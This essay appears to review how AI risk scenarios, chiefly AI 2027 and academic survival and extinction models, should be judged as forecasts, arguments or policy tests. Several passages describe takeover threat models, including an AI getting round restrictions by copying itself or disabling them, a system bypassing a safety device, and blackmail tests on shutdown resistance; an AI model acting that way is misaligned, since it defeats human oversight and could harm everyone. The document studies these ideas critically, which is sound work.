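titotal also found that past data could not identify the right curve. There were only eleven data points. A curve of the accelerating kind fitted them about as well as another that titotal made up, but the first gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. With six different curves, titotal got superhuman coders in less than a year, in ten years, or never, and endorsed none of the six.

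Lifland's main argument for acceleration does not depend on past data. He expects AI systems to become better than people at tasks of any length, and such a system has no finite horizon. He also thinks that someone who can do a hundred-year task needs few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks takes many. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend upwards eventually, but it does not show when. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations.

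He and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, and agreed to correct several of them. They did not think the criticism overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They said that more empirical testing of the model was not currently feasible and that they knew of no better model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model's graphs must match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. But *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply, says its author had independently given the accelerating curve a probability of about zero.

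The authors' conclusion can still hold despite the criticism, because showing that something is a serious possibility takes much less evidence than predicting its date. But the model adds little to the authors' judgement, because they chose the shape of the curve, the threshold and the speed of acceleration largely by intuition, and those choices determine the answer. Someone who trusts the authors' intuitions about AI may still take the date seriously, but should not count the model as a separate reason to do so.

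### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real change relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published, and in the scenario the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so by simple division it moved at a third of the predicted pace.

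Overall, the authors estimate that progress has run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. This figure measures speed, not accuracy. If every event in the scenario happened in the right order but late, the pace would still be below 100 per cent.

The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Over the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent. The authors preferred to average within each category of prediction and then across categories, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight each ran at 53 per cent. The mean of all 15 would be about 75 per cent. If the other eight fell into four categories, averaging by category would give about 62 per cent, because computing power would count for a fifth of the total instead of nearly half.

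The authors' reason is sensible. They are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI systems will be able to do with it, and capabilities can be measured directly. The choice also lowers their own score, so they are unlikely to have made it to flatter themselves. But it greatly changes their next forecast. In the scenario, AI progresses during 2027 from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond the best humans at everything. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 per cent, it would run from May 2027 to July 2028, so superintelligence would arrive almost a year earlier.

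The difference is even larger for the time horizon, which grew at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which prediction is used. The higher figure comes from comparing METR's measurements with a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The lower figure uses the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. titotal had complained about this graph in June 2025, and Lifland had agreed that it did not represent the model.

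The 1.04 figure is the right one for judging the model, although many other curves would also have passed that test. Readers saw a different curve, so the accuracy of the forecast they received should be judged by 0.66. Reporting both figures deserves credit, because reporting only 1.04 would have meant grading a forecast that hardly anyone had read.

The other results were mixed. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72, but the best real score was 74.5. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The authors also judged most of their descriptions to be on pace. For example, AI agents did struggle to become widely used as personal assistants. They admitted that some descriptions were easy because they were already true at publication. The scenario placed OpenBrain's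 rivals three to nine months behind it, but the leading American companies were within about two months of each other. One reader asked how the authors could grade that prediction without saying which company was in the lead.

The forecasters graded their first-year predictions against reality but did not grade a baseline, such as the continuation of existing trends, so the results do not show whether the scenario predicted better than that baseline would have. *AI 2027* also says that it relied heavily on extending straight lines for 2025 and 2026, and that its uncertainty increases substantially after that, when AI starts to accelerate its own development. Someone who expected steady progress without that acceleration could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. Agreement in the early years therefore does little to tell the two views apart, as with *The Limits to Growth*.

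Kokotajlo and Lifland have nonetheless come to expect AGI later. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2028 to 2030, and his own to about 2035. He added that recent news, including Anthropic's revenue growth, might move both dates a little earlier. Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20 per cent.

### An earlier scenario

Many people took *AI 2027* seriously because Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted the development of AI year by year. He reviewed it with Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

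Kokotajlo made several impressive correct predictions. He expected AI companies to spend over $100 million on training a model, and to earn enough in 2023 to recover the cost. He described models that write notes to themselves before answering and groups of models that check each other's work, and both became common. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He thought 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, and Collier agreed that it was.

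His worst miss was expecting AI to make propaganda and censorship so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate versions of the internet. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, partly because new factories took longer to build than he had thought. He imagined that developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also predicted that AI assistants would play video games with their users, and admitted that he should have worked out the cost.

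This is a better record than most people writing in 2021 could show, but it is hard to say how much better. Kokotajlo graded himself, in conversation with an admiring interviewer, and said his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge properly. There is also a selection effect, since people went back to this essay because so much of it came true. If dozens of people had written such scenarios, the most accurate one would have looked impressive even if its accuracy was due to luck. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have done as well but were too busy to write it down.

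He does not claim that one success guarantees another. *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier essay, but he told Collier that it covers more technological transitions, including the one in which AI takes over AI research. He foresaw how companies would turn text predictors into assistants, which is some evidence that he understands the field but weaker evidence about what AI systems will do once they are much more capable than people.

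### What writing it taught, and what reading it teaches

Kokotajlo has also defended scenarios for their effects on understanding. He told Collier that writing out a possibility in full can change one's mind about how plausible it is. A future that sounded crazy may turn out to consist of steps that each make sense, or the writer may find plot holes and be unable to fix them. He also thinks a story can clear up confusion between people who argue in abstractions such as "fast takeoff". If two people have both written dated scenarios, they can look for the point where the scenarios diverge and later check who was right.

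In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said that while writing an earlier scenario at OpenAI, he realized that companies that had fallen behind would have a reason to start demanding safety regulation. He also learned from one of the war games for *AI 2027*, in which players asked their AI systems to invent reliable lie detectors. Treaties became easier to reach because leaders could check whether the other side was complying, but the president also used the lie detectors to test loyalty, which led to a coup. Lifland's example was that the team tried for some time to write an ending in which people needed much longer than a few months to make AI safe and still succeeded, but every version seemed unrealistic to them.

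These are definite ideas that people can examine and argue about, so they are better evidence of learning than a feeling of insight is. They don't show that the authors learned something true, because failing to write a realistic happy ending may reflect how hard the problem is or how the authors think about politics. A story without plot holes can also be very improbable, and the experiments on imagined outcomes suggest that people who find each step sensible will become too confident in the whole story.

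Most of these lessons came from writing or playing, which readers of the finished scenario don't do. The authors hoped readers would write alternative scenarios and offered prizes, but by their own standard this part of the project did not succeed. Kokotajlo said about 15 people entered, mostly with work of very low quality, and Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario.

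### Huang's objection

The strongest criticism of the scenario's effects comes from Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that people should treat the future as something they make, whereas *AI 2027* presents it as something that happens to them. In the scenario, businesses replace workers as soon as the technology allows, although people in real businesses make such decisions slowly and for many reasons. Safety researchers who fear misaligned AI hand over their research to AI with too few checks. Countries and institutions coordinate little, and a couple of votes on a committee decide the fate of humanity. The scenario doesn't show readers who want to prevent the catastrophe where to start.

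Huang also objects to how AI 2027 presents uncertainty. It draws a particular curve and then warns that the margin of error is very wide. She asks why, if the margin is that wide, it draws this curve and not a completely different one. By the time readers reach the warning, the curve has already become their starting point. She also finds the scenario hard to evaluate because it runs so smoothly that she can't tell which claims rest on which research, or which ones its authors would stand behind.

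Kokotajlo answered her online, and Huang summarized his reply fairly. He did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he did not think the scenario would influence events that much. He planned to give recommendations later, because they would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a public discussion to having a few powerful people use their influence in private. The group has since published *AI 2040*, which contains recommendations. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and should have waited until he could publish the scenario and the recommendations together.

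He also admitted to jasmi.news that he worries AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money and to justify cutting corners, and that this keeps him up at night a bit. His defence is that the companies would find some other excuse anyway, and that the public needs to know about the danger. He compares keeping quiet to sitting in a bus heading for a cliff and saying nothing in case the driver accelerates.

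The comparison to a cliff works only if the danger is real. If AI 2027 is roughly right about the default future, it would be irresponsible to hide that forecast, and Huang's complaint is about emphasis and timing. If it is badly wrong, it has frightened people and perhaps encouraged a race for no good reason. Huang's objection about human choice also bears on accuracy. If institutions are better at coordinating than AI 2027 assumes, the scenario is a worse forecast as well as a more discouraging one.

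Both sides offer little evidence about how AI 2027 affected readers. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and a video about the scenario later got millions of views. Lifland thinks that many readers correctly came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, and that newcomers to AI safety who start with the scenario probably understand the danger better. Huang knows someone in AI safety who found the scenario depressing, and titotal has seen people base life decisions on it. These accounts may all be true, but visits and views measure only reach, and a few acquaintances are too few to show how a typical reader changed. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments, but they tested only headlines.

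The note about 2027 is modest evidence that some readers misunderstood the scenario, since the authors added it for that reason. Kokotajlo thinks most people realized the scenario was only one possibility. A survey could easily have checked this by asking readers, before and after reading, for their probability of AGI by the end of 2027. If their answers rose well above the authors' own probability, the scenario had made those readers more confident than its authors were.

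### A forecast when it succeeds, a story when it fails?

Critics suspect that defenders call *AI 2027* a forecast when it is right and a story when it is wrong. Huang complains that its authors send mixed signals by advertising their skill as forecasters while saying that they are not attached to this particular scenario. We can test the critics' suspicion by checking whether a defender judges the scenario by the same claims when giving credit as when assigning blame.

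AI 2027 mostly accepts being judged on accuracy. It called its scenario a forecast before its authors knew how 2025 would turn out. It also warned that the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so its stated uncertainty was not an excuse added after a failure. Kokotajlo can hardly defend the scenario as fiction, because he told jasmi.news that most fiction is dangerous to learn from, since its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly. The grading of the scenario's predictions includes misses, and its authors moved their dates.

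However, the AI Futures Project's grading method makes it easier to avoid calling the forecast false. Huang's interviewer predicted in 2025 that if some event failed to happen on time, the authors would say that the general trend was still consistent with the forecast. Reporting that events are moving at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace comes close to that. It assumes that the world is following the scenario's path and measures only how fast. If there is no AGI by 2035, the same method could report a pace of 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project does say that one should check whether things are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it gives no rule for deciding when they have.

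Kokotajlo's review of the 2021 essay has a similar weakness. He told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda, then added that its effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realizing. That is possible, but if nobody can tell whether the prediction came true, it should not count in any record.

Some admirers do judge AI 2027 by its effects, as the critics suspect. They say the details are meant to make the danger concrete, not to be correct, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' stated goal. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo for jasmi.news, is more consistent. She doubts many of the predictions but values the scenario for the conversation it started, so she doesn't need to change her standard when a prediction fails.

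In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who had helped with *AI 2027* suggests a standard that combines the two. The commenter holds that good writing is compelling only if its claims are true, and that *AI 2027* comes close to this ideal. The ideal is a good one, but testing whether the scenario meets it would require giving other readers an equally polished version with false claims and seeing whether they believed it less.

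### What can be scored

Some of the scenario's claims will be easy to check, and others may never be.

| Claim | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| The leading AI company has a yearly revenue rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by 2026 | Yes, from company accounts and share sales |
| AI makes software research for AI 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Only roughly. In a METR trial, AI tools slowed developers down, while Anthropic's staff typically reported that they doubled coding speed |
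| The 80 per cent time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | In principle, but long horizons are hard to measure |
| AI automates all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year | Yes, if people agree on definitions beforehand |
| The AI systems value power and similar things for their own sake | Not with present methods, which cannot reliably reveal a system's goals |
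| Slowing down for a few months prevents the catastrophe | Only if someone slows down, and even then nobody can see what would have happened otherwise |
| AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030 | Survival can refute it, but if it came true there might be nobody to score it |

The 2027 deadline will probably attract the most attention, but missing it would be only weak evidence against Kokotajlo, while meeting it would be strong evidence for him. He gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of that year, whereas a sceptic might give it 1 per cent. If AGI arrives in time, the odds that Kokotajlo is the better guide rise by a factor of 20. If it does not, they fall by only about 19 per cent (0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81).

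The endings are even harder to test because they branch from a single decision. The authors did not publish an agreed probability for each ending, and Lifland says they disagreed about the exact figures. Without agreed probabilities, a reader can't tell how surprised to be if people survive. If OpenBrain's real counterparts slow down and nothing terrible happens, that would fit the slowdown ending and the view that the danger was never there equally well.

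## AI risk scenarios not offered as forecasts

As with nuclear war, nobody would be left to check a correct forecast that AI will kill everyone. If the forecast is wrong, waiting will provide little evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction this century at 10 per cent, with the same risk every year, and a critic puts it at zero. Each decade of survival multiplies the odds favouring the forecaster over the critic by 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.99, and a whole century would lower those odds by only a tenth. People who want to judge an extinction scenario therefore need tests they can apply beforehand, and the right test depends on the scenario's purpose.

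Many people who write AI risk scenarios do not claim that the scenarios are likely. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories because people in policy debates often ask "But how?" when they hear that AI might cause extinction. To answer that question, a story only has to be possible, so a critic has to find a step that could not happen. Scenarios used to test an argument, map the possibilities or find faults in a policy have to meet higher standards.

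### Testing an argument

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it would not. Even gathering indirect evidence may require building powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the risk is real. They therefore ask which theoretical models could help assess the risk, without taking a side on whether it exists.

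They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points straight at the Moon and is too slow to arrive before the Moon moves. Neither knows enough physics to calculate the real flight, but they can still test Bob's argument with a much cruder model, provided it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the journey time, which his argument depends on. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose, however accurate it is in other ways. Alice and Bob must also make some attempt at realism, so they cannot simply invent a speed for the Moon.

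Some rough figures show how far such a model can go. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, moves at about 1 kilometre per second and has a radius of about 1,740 kilometres. A rocket aimed at its centre will miss if the Moon moves further than its own radius before the rocket arrives, which takes it about 1,740 seconds, or 29 minutes. To get there in time, the rocket would need an average speed of

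384,000 km / 1,740 s ≈ 220 km per second

The Apollo spacecraft took about three days, during which the Moon moves about 260,000 kilometres. Bob's argument is right by a wide margin, even though the model leaves out gravity and fuel. The calculation also needs the Moon's size, which Kovarik and colleagues point out is missing from a model that seems to contain everything relevant.

The result supports Bob's argument but does not prove that Alice will fail, because she can aim ahead of the Moon. Even if his argument had been wrong, the rocket might have missed for some other reason.

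Kovarik and colleagues then apply the method to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They name it after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument they examine goes roughly as follows:

1. People will not manage to specify exactly what they value.
2. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources.
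3. People need those surroundings to survive. They would also object, which gives the system a reason to remove them first.
4. A powerful enough system could get round any restrictions. It might work through people or organizations, copy itself, disable the restriction, or do something nobody had foreseen.

Each step rules out some models. A model in which an AI system can choose only between actions labelled "help" and "harm" is no use for studying how hard it is to specify what people value. The second step cannot occur in a virtual meeting room whose furniture nobody can dismantle. The model also needs an outcome that stands for extinction, and at least one of the ways around restrictions in the fourth step. Proving a result also requires working out the system's best strategies, which would be hopeless in a perfect simulation of the world.

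Each of these requirements makes the model harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met them all might be too complex to solve, so scientists could be unable to detect the danger, if it exists, with current methods. They allow that researchers might split the problem into smaller ones. Anthropic's blackmail tests, for example, provide some evidence about what an AI model does when people try to shut it down. They also concede that the hypothesis is about unlimited optimization, which may not be achievable, so even proving it would not show that any real system will kill people.

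Written scenarios can fail the way the model with a "harm" button does. If the writer decides that the AI seeks power and that every safeguard breaks, she has assumed the steps she was supposed to examine. Writing the story may expose a gap in the argument but cannot show that the argument is sound.

### Mapping the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If people survive, at least one premise must be false, and the three philosophers describe four ways in which that could happen:

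- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity might survive advanced AI and raises difficulties with each. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, but money and talent are pouring into the field, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. Countries might ban the research, but each has a reason to carry on while others stop. Powerful AI systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, but they may come into conflict with people over resources and over people's plans to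 control them. People might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, but this oversight has to work for a very long time, while systems become more powerful and small risks add up.

If each letter stands for the probability that a survival story comes true when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is

*P*(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
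|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk of AI destroying humanity is significant, at least about 5 per cent. Even someone who gives extremely powerful AI only a 20 per cent chance of ever arriving would have to be 75 per cent sure that people would survive it to bring the risk down to 5 per cent. They consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and a drastic loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figures are not comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

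The formula combines four guesses into one but does not help anyone choose between the rows. Cappelen and colleagues say their approach has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to survive. But one can also describe the same catastrophe as a series of steps that must all happen, and then each step looks doubtful and the burden falls on the pessimist. A consistent person would get the same answer from both descriptions, so if her answers differ, she has made a mistake in at least one of them.

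Some published objections to the formula imply that its estimates are too high, and others that they are too low. According to Cappelen and colleagues' replies to their critics, the philosopher Leonard Dung objected that they had left out some survival stories, such as one in which there are many superhuman systems and the aligned ones restrain the others. In that case, the formula gives only an upper bound on the risk. If the moderate optimist added a fifth story with a probability of 0.5, her estimate would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people have long experience of guests failing to turn up and none of living with superhuman AI.

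Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, gives a reason why the estimate could be too low. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, AI spreads through banks, armies and governments and gradually makes them more fragile, until a shock makes them collapse together. Financial crises happen this way, without any single powerful bank causing them. A technical plateau would not end the danger, because weaker AI could still cause a collapse. Suppose the moderate optimist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of such a collapse even if progress stalls. That adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, and nearly doubles her estimate to 11.25 per cent.

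Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI systems eventually caused extinction, they were powerful enough to do so, and by definition there was no technical plateau. This preserves the formula but changes what the first probability means. A reader who wrote 0.5 because she expects progress to stall now has to consider whether stalled AI would be safe for thousands of years, and she may want a lower number.

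The map is more useful for deciding what to do. People who count on oversight should invest in ways to detect and switch off dangerous systems. People who count on alignment may want to treat AI systems well, so that the systems have less reason for conflict. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for it. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a more powerful system bypasses the device and destroys humanity.

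Vredenburgh doubts that this will work for accumulative risks. Before the financial crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so small failures gave no warning until reserves were low everywhere. She also objects that a regulator who allowed an accident to get a ban would be using the victims as mere means. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they want people to respond to accidents, not to cause or allow them. None of these arguments depends on the percentages, and everyone can weigh them today, which is the main benefit of the map.

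A set of risk scenarios fails if it leaves out an important possibility. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this by dividing scenarios according to whether anyone intended to kill. If someone did, it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. These two categories cover every scenario, but the unintended one is too broad to give a government much help in deciding where to start.

### Testing a policy

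The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is failing to act in their own interests for no good reason. The exercise shows that some plans lack concrete steps. For example, a person who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may have no idea who would do what. Other plans end too early, so someone who wants the United States to build human-level AI a year before China has to explain how the country would use that year, such as by sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China access or enjoying the economic growth.

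The group's best example comes from a scenario it was then writing, in which the United States and China agreed to pause development before AI could take over coding. The group realized that neither country could rely on such an agreement without technology to check that the other was complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme to develop the technology. This improved the plan whether or not anything in the scenario comes true.

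The AI Futures Project treats writing a story in which a policy works as a minimum requirement, like asking a builder for a blueprint. But an inventive writer can probably do this for almost any policy. A failure may also be the writer's fault, as when the project could not write an ending for *AI 2027* in which people needed years to make AI safe and succeeded.

Whether a policy looks useful also depends on the scenario used to test it. *Scenario Scrutiny* finds that making developers legally liable for harm would not address the main problem in *AI 2027*, where two companies are months apart in a race and a lawsuit would come too late. It says liability could still help if the main danger is malicious use. One reader commented that governments often act on ego or whim, so a scenario in which everybody follows their incentives may be unrealistic.

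Testing a policy against scenarios that its supporters did not choose keeps them from picking ones that favour it. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British government in June 2026, describes five futures based on six major uncertainties. They leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and work out what changes. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, also has five scenarios, ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion. A follow-up, CFG's *AI Preparedness*, uses them to identify twenty policy options and warns against betting heavily on a single outcome. Five scenarios are a better test than one, but a policy that passes all five may still depend on a mistaken assumption they share.

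Some faults appear only when a scenario covers many decisions. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, which says roughly that governments should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose that each new AI system adds a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe, independently of the rest. A regulator who judges the systems one at a time may reasonably approve each of them. After 1,000 approvals, the chance of catastrophe is

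1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A regulator who considered all 1,000 together might refuse, and the principle does not say which way to count.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario written to recommend a policy. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo made the same distinction in a July interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

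If the two governments never agree, that will not show whether the plan would have worked. But the recommendation depends on claims that people can dispute now: that superintelligence is possible fairly soon, that the two governments can reach and enforce an agreement, and that the extra years would make the technology safer. If superintelligence is decades away anyway, the plan would restrict research for little benefit. The plan does not depend on superintelligent AI inevitably destroying humanity, an idea that Semafor reports people who want faster progress have dismissed. A delay could be justified at a much lower probability, just as a town may build a flood barrier without being certain of a flood.

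### Mixing description, prediction and advice

Two widely discussed works from 2025 are harder to classify. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does these things more cheaply, people may gradually lose their influence. The paper mainly argues for a mechanism, so the test from the rocket example applies. Researchers could not evaluate this mechanism with a model of the economy that leaves out governments. They can also look for it in existing societies, for example by asking whether governments that rely on oil revenue and need few taxpayers are less responsive to their citizens.

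In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present their thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly. They would rather make society more resilient than drastically restrict the technology. They say they want to set out a worldview, not to prove a single proposition, which invites readers to ask whether it is coherent and makes sense of events. That is a lenient standard, because a worldview can be coherent and wrong. Their prediction about the pace of change deserves a stricter standard, since people can check it against figures for adoption and productivity.

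Neither work centres on a sudden takeover, but they suggest different lessons about slow change. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it gives institutions time to adapt. In the other work, people may adapt to each small loss of influence until they can no longer reverse the losses. Evidence that AI is spreading slowly would support the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* but wouldn't show which lesson is right. The AI Futures Project published a post called "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" and later another on the common ground between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*.

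### Unstated assumptions

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied what scholars take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans and infer its general abilities from games and benchmarks. Many also assume that AI will become conscious or sentient, without explaining how. Precise-looking probabilities are common, and the researchers think these give authors unearned authority. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, political conditions or corporate power that AI development depends on.

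These are serious faults in a forecast, but Bareis and colleagues describe their frequency mostly in words such as "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell exactly how common each one is. They also conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. That conclusion doesn't follow from their review, because an author who ignores the supply of chips has failed to support her dates but may still be right that a sufficiently powerful system would be hard to control.

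Whether an omission matters also depends on the purpose. Kovarik and colleagues leave aside whether anyone can build such powerful AI because they are examining a different part of the argument. In a forecast, that omission would be a serious flaw. *AI 2027*, which came out too late for the review, does better on this point because it makes several predictions about computing power.

Montgomery and Nelson object to using fictional scenarios to make predictions. President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Before the invasion of Iraq, American officials followed a "one percent doctrine", which required them to treat a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real as a certainty. In both cases a possibility influenced policy without anyone properly asking how likely it was. Montgomery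 and Nelson do want people to consider the likelier dangers of AI, which include an AI that deliberately seizes power. Their example of an exotic disaster is an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips.

They advise writers to change as little about the world as possible and avoid heroic assumptions about technology, but be creative enough to suggest something new. Historians can follow similar advice when they imagine an alternative past, because they know how the real one went. Applied to the future, the advice amounts to a forecast that change will be modest. A careful writer who followed it in 2022 would probably have left out AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters considered very unlikely at the time.

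The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann had made a related objection in 2007 about the ethics of nanotechnology. He criticized what he called speculative ethics for a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase that Bareis and colleagues apply to AI. A writer first says that if some technology appears, it will have terrible consequences, then discusses those consequences as though they were already on their way. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which is scarce, on problems that may never arise.

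The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was a red herring. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, even if it is not a current problem or the one most likely to arise. If they avoided speculative cases, nobody would offer scientists ethical guidance until it was too late to be much use. She shows that a low probability is not enough reason to ignore a scenario. She does not answer the complaint about the missing "if", because anyone comparing the value of two projects still needs some idea of how likely each problem is.

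### Reassuring scenarios

All these objections apply to comforting stories too. Someone who says that AI will cure diseases if it remains under control, and concludes that developers should hurry, has dropped the "if" as Nordmann described. In the experiments on imagined outcomes, imagining a pleasant outcome also raised people's expectations, so the experiments give no reason to think that only frightening stories mislead people.

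*Scenario Scrutiny* questions one such story, in which AI replaces workers and governments retrain them, as they did after earlier inventions. If AI can do all office work, the workers have to move to manual jobs or to jobs in which customers want a human being. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the new jobs after superintelligence will be "very people-centric". He would need to say how many such jobs there will be, and how long AI systems doing AI research will take to build good robots. People who call the alarming scenarios speculative should ask the same questions about this one.

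Precise estimates of AI risk are no more trustworthy when they are low. Bareis and colleagues cite a paper in which Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini suggest that AI systems built around language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Goldstein is also one of the three philosophers who used survival stories to reach an estimate of 5 per cent or more. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the larger one covers more kinds of disaster over a longer period. Still, a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different impression of the danger from a reader who saw only the other.

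Bareis and colleagues' checklist includes whether an author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. A company can profit from making its products seem frighteningly powerful, but also from persuading regulators that the products are harmless. In either case, a suspicious motive is a reason to check the claims more carefully.

Alarming and reassuring scenarios differ in the harm that can come from wrongly believing them. A government that wrongly believes an alarming scenario may delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives. If it wrongly believes a reassuring one, it may have no chance to correct the mistake. That is a reason to spend more on preventing a catastrophe than its probability alone would justify, but not evidence that the catastrophe is likely.
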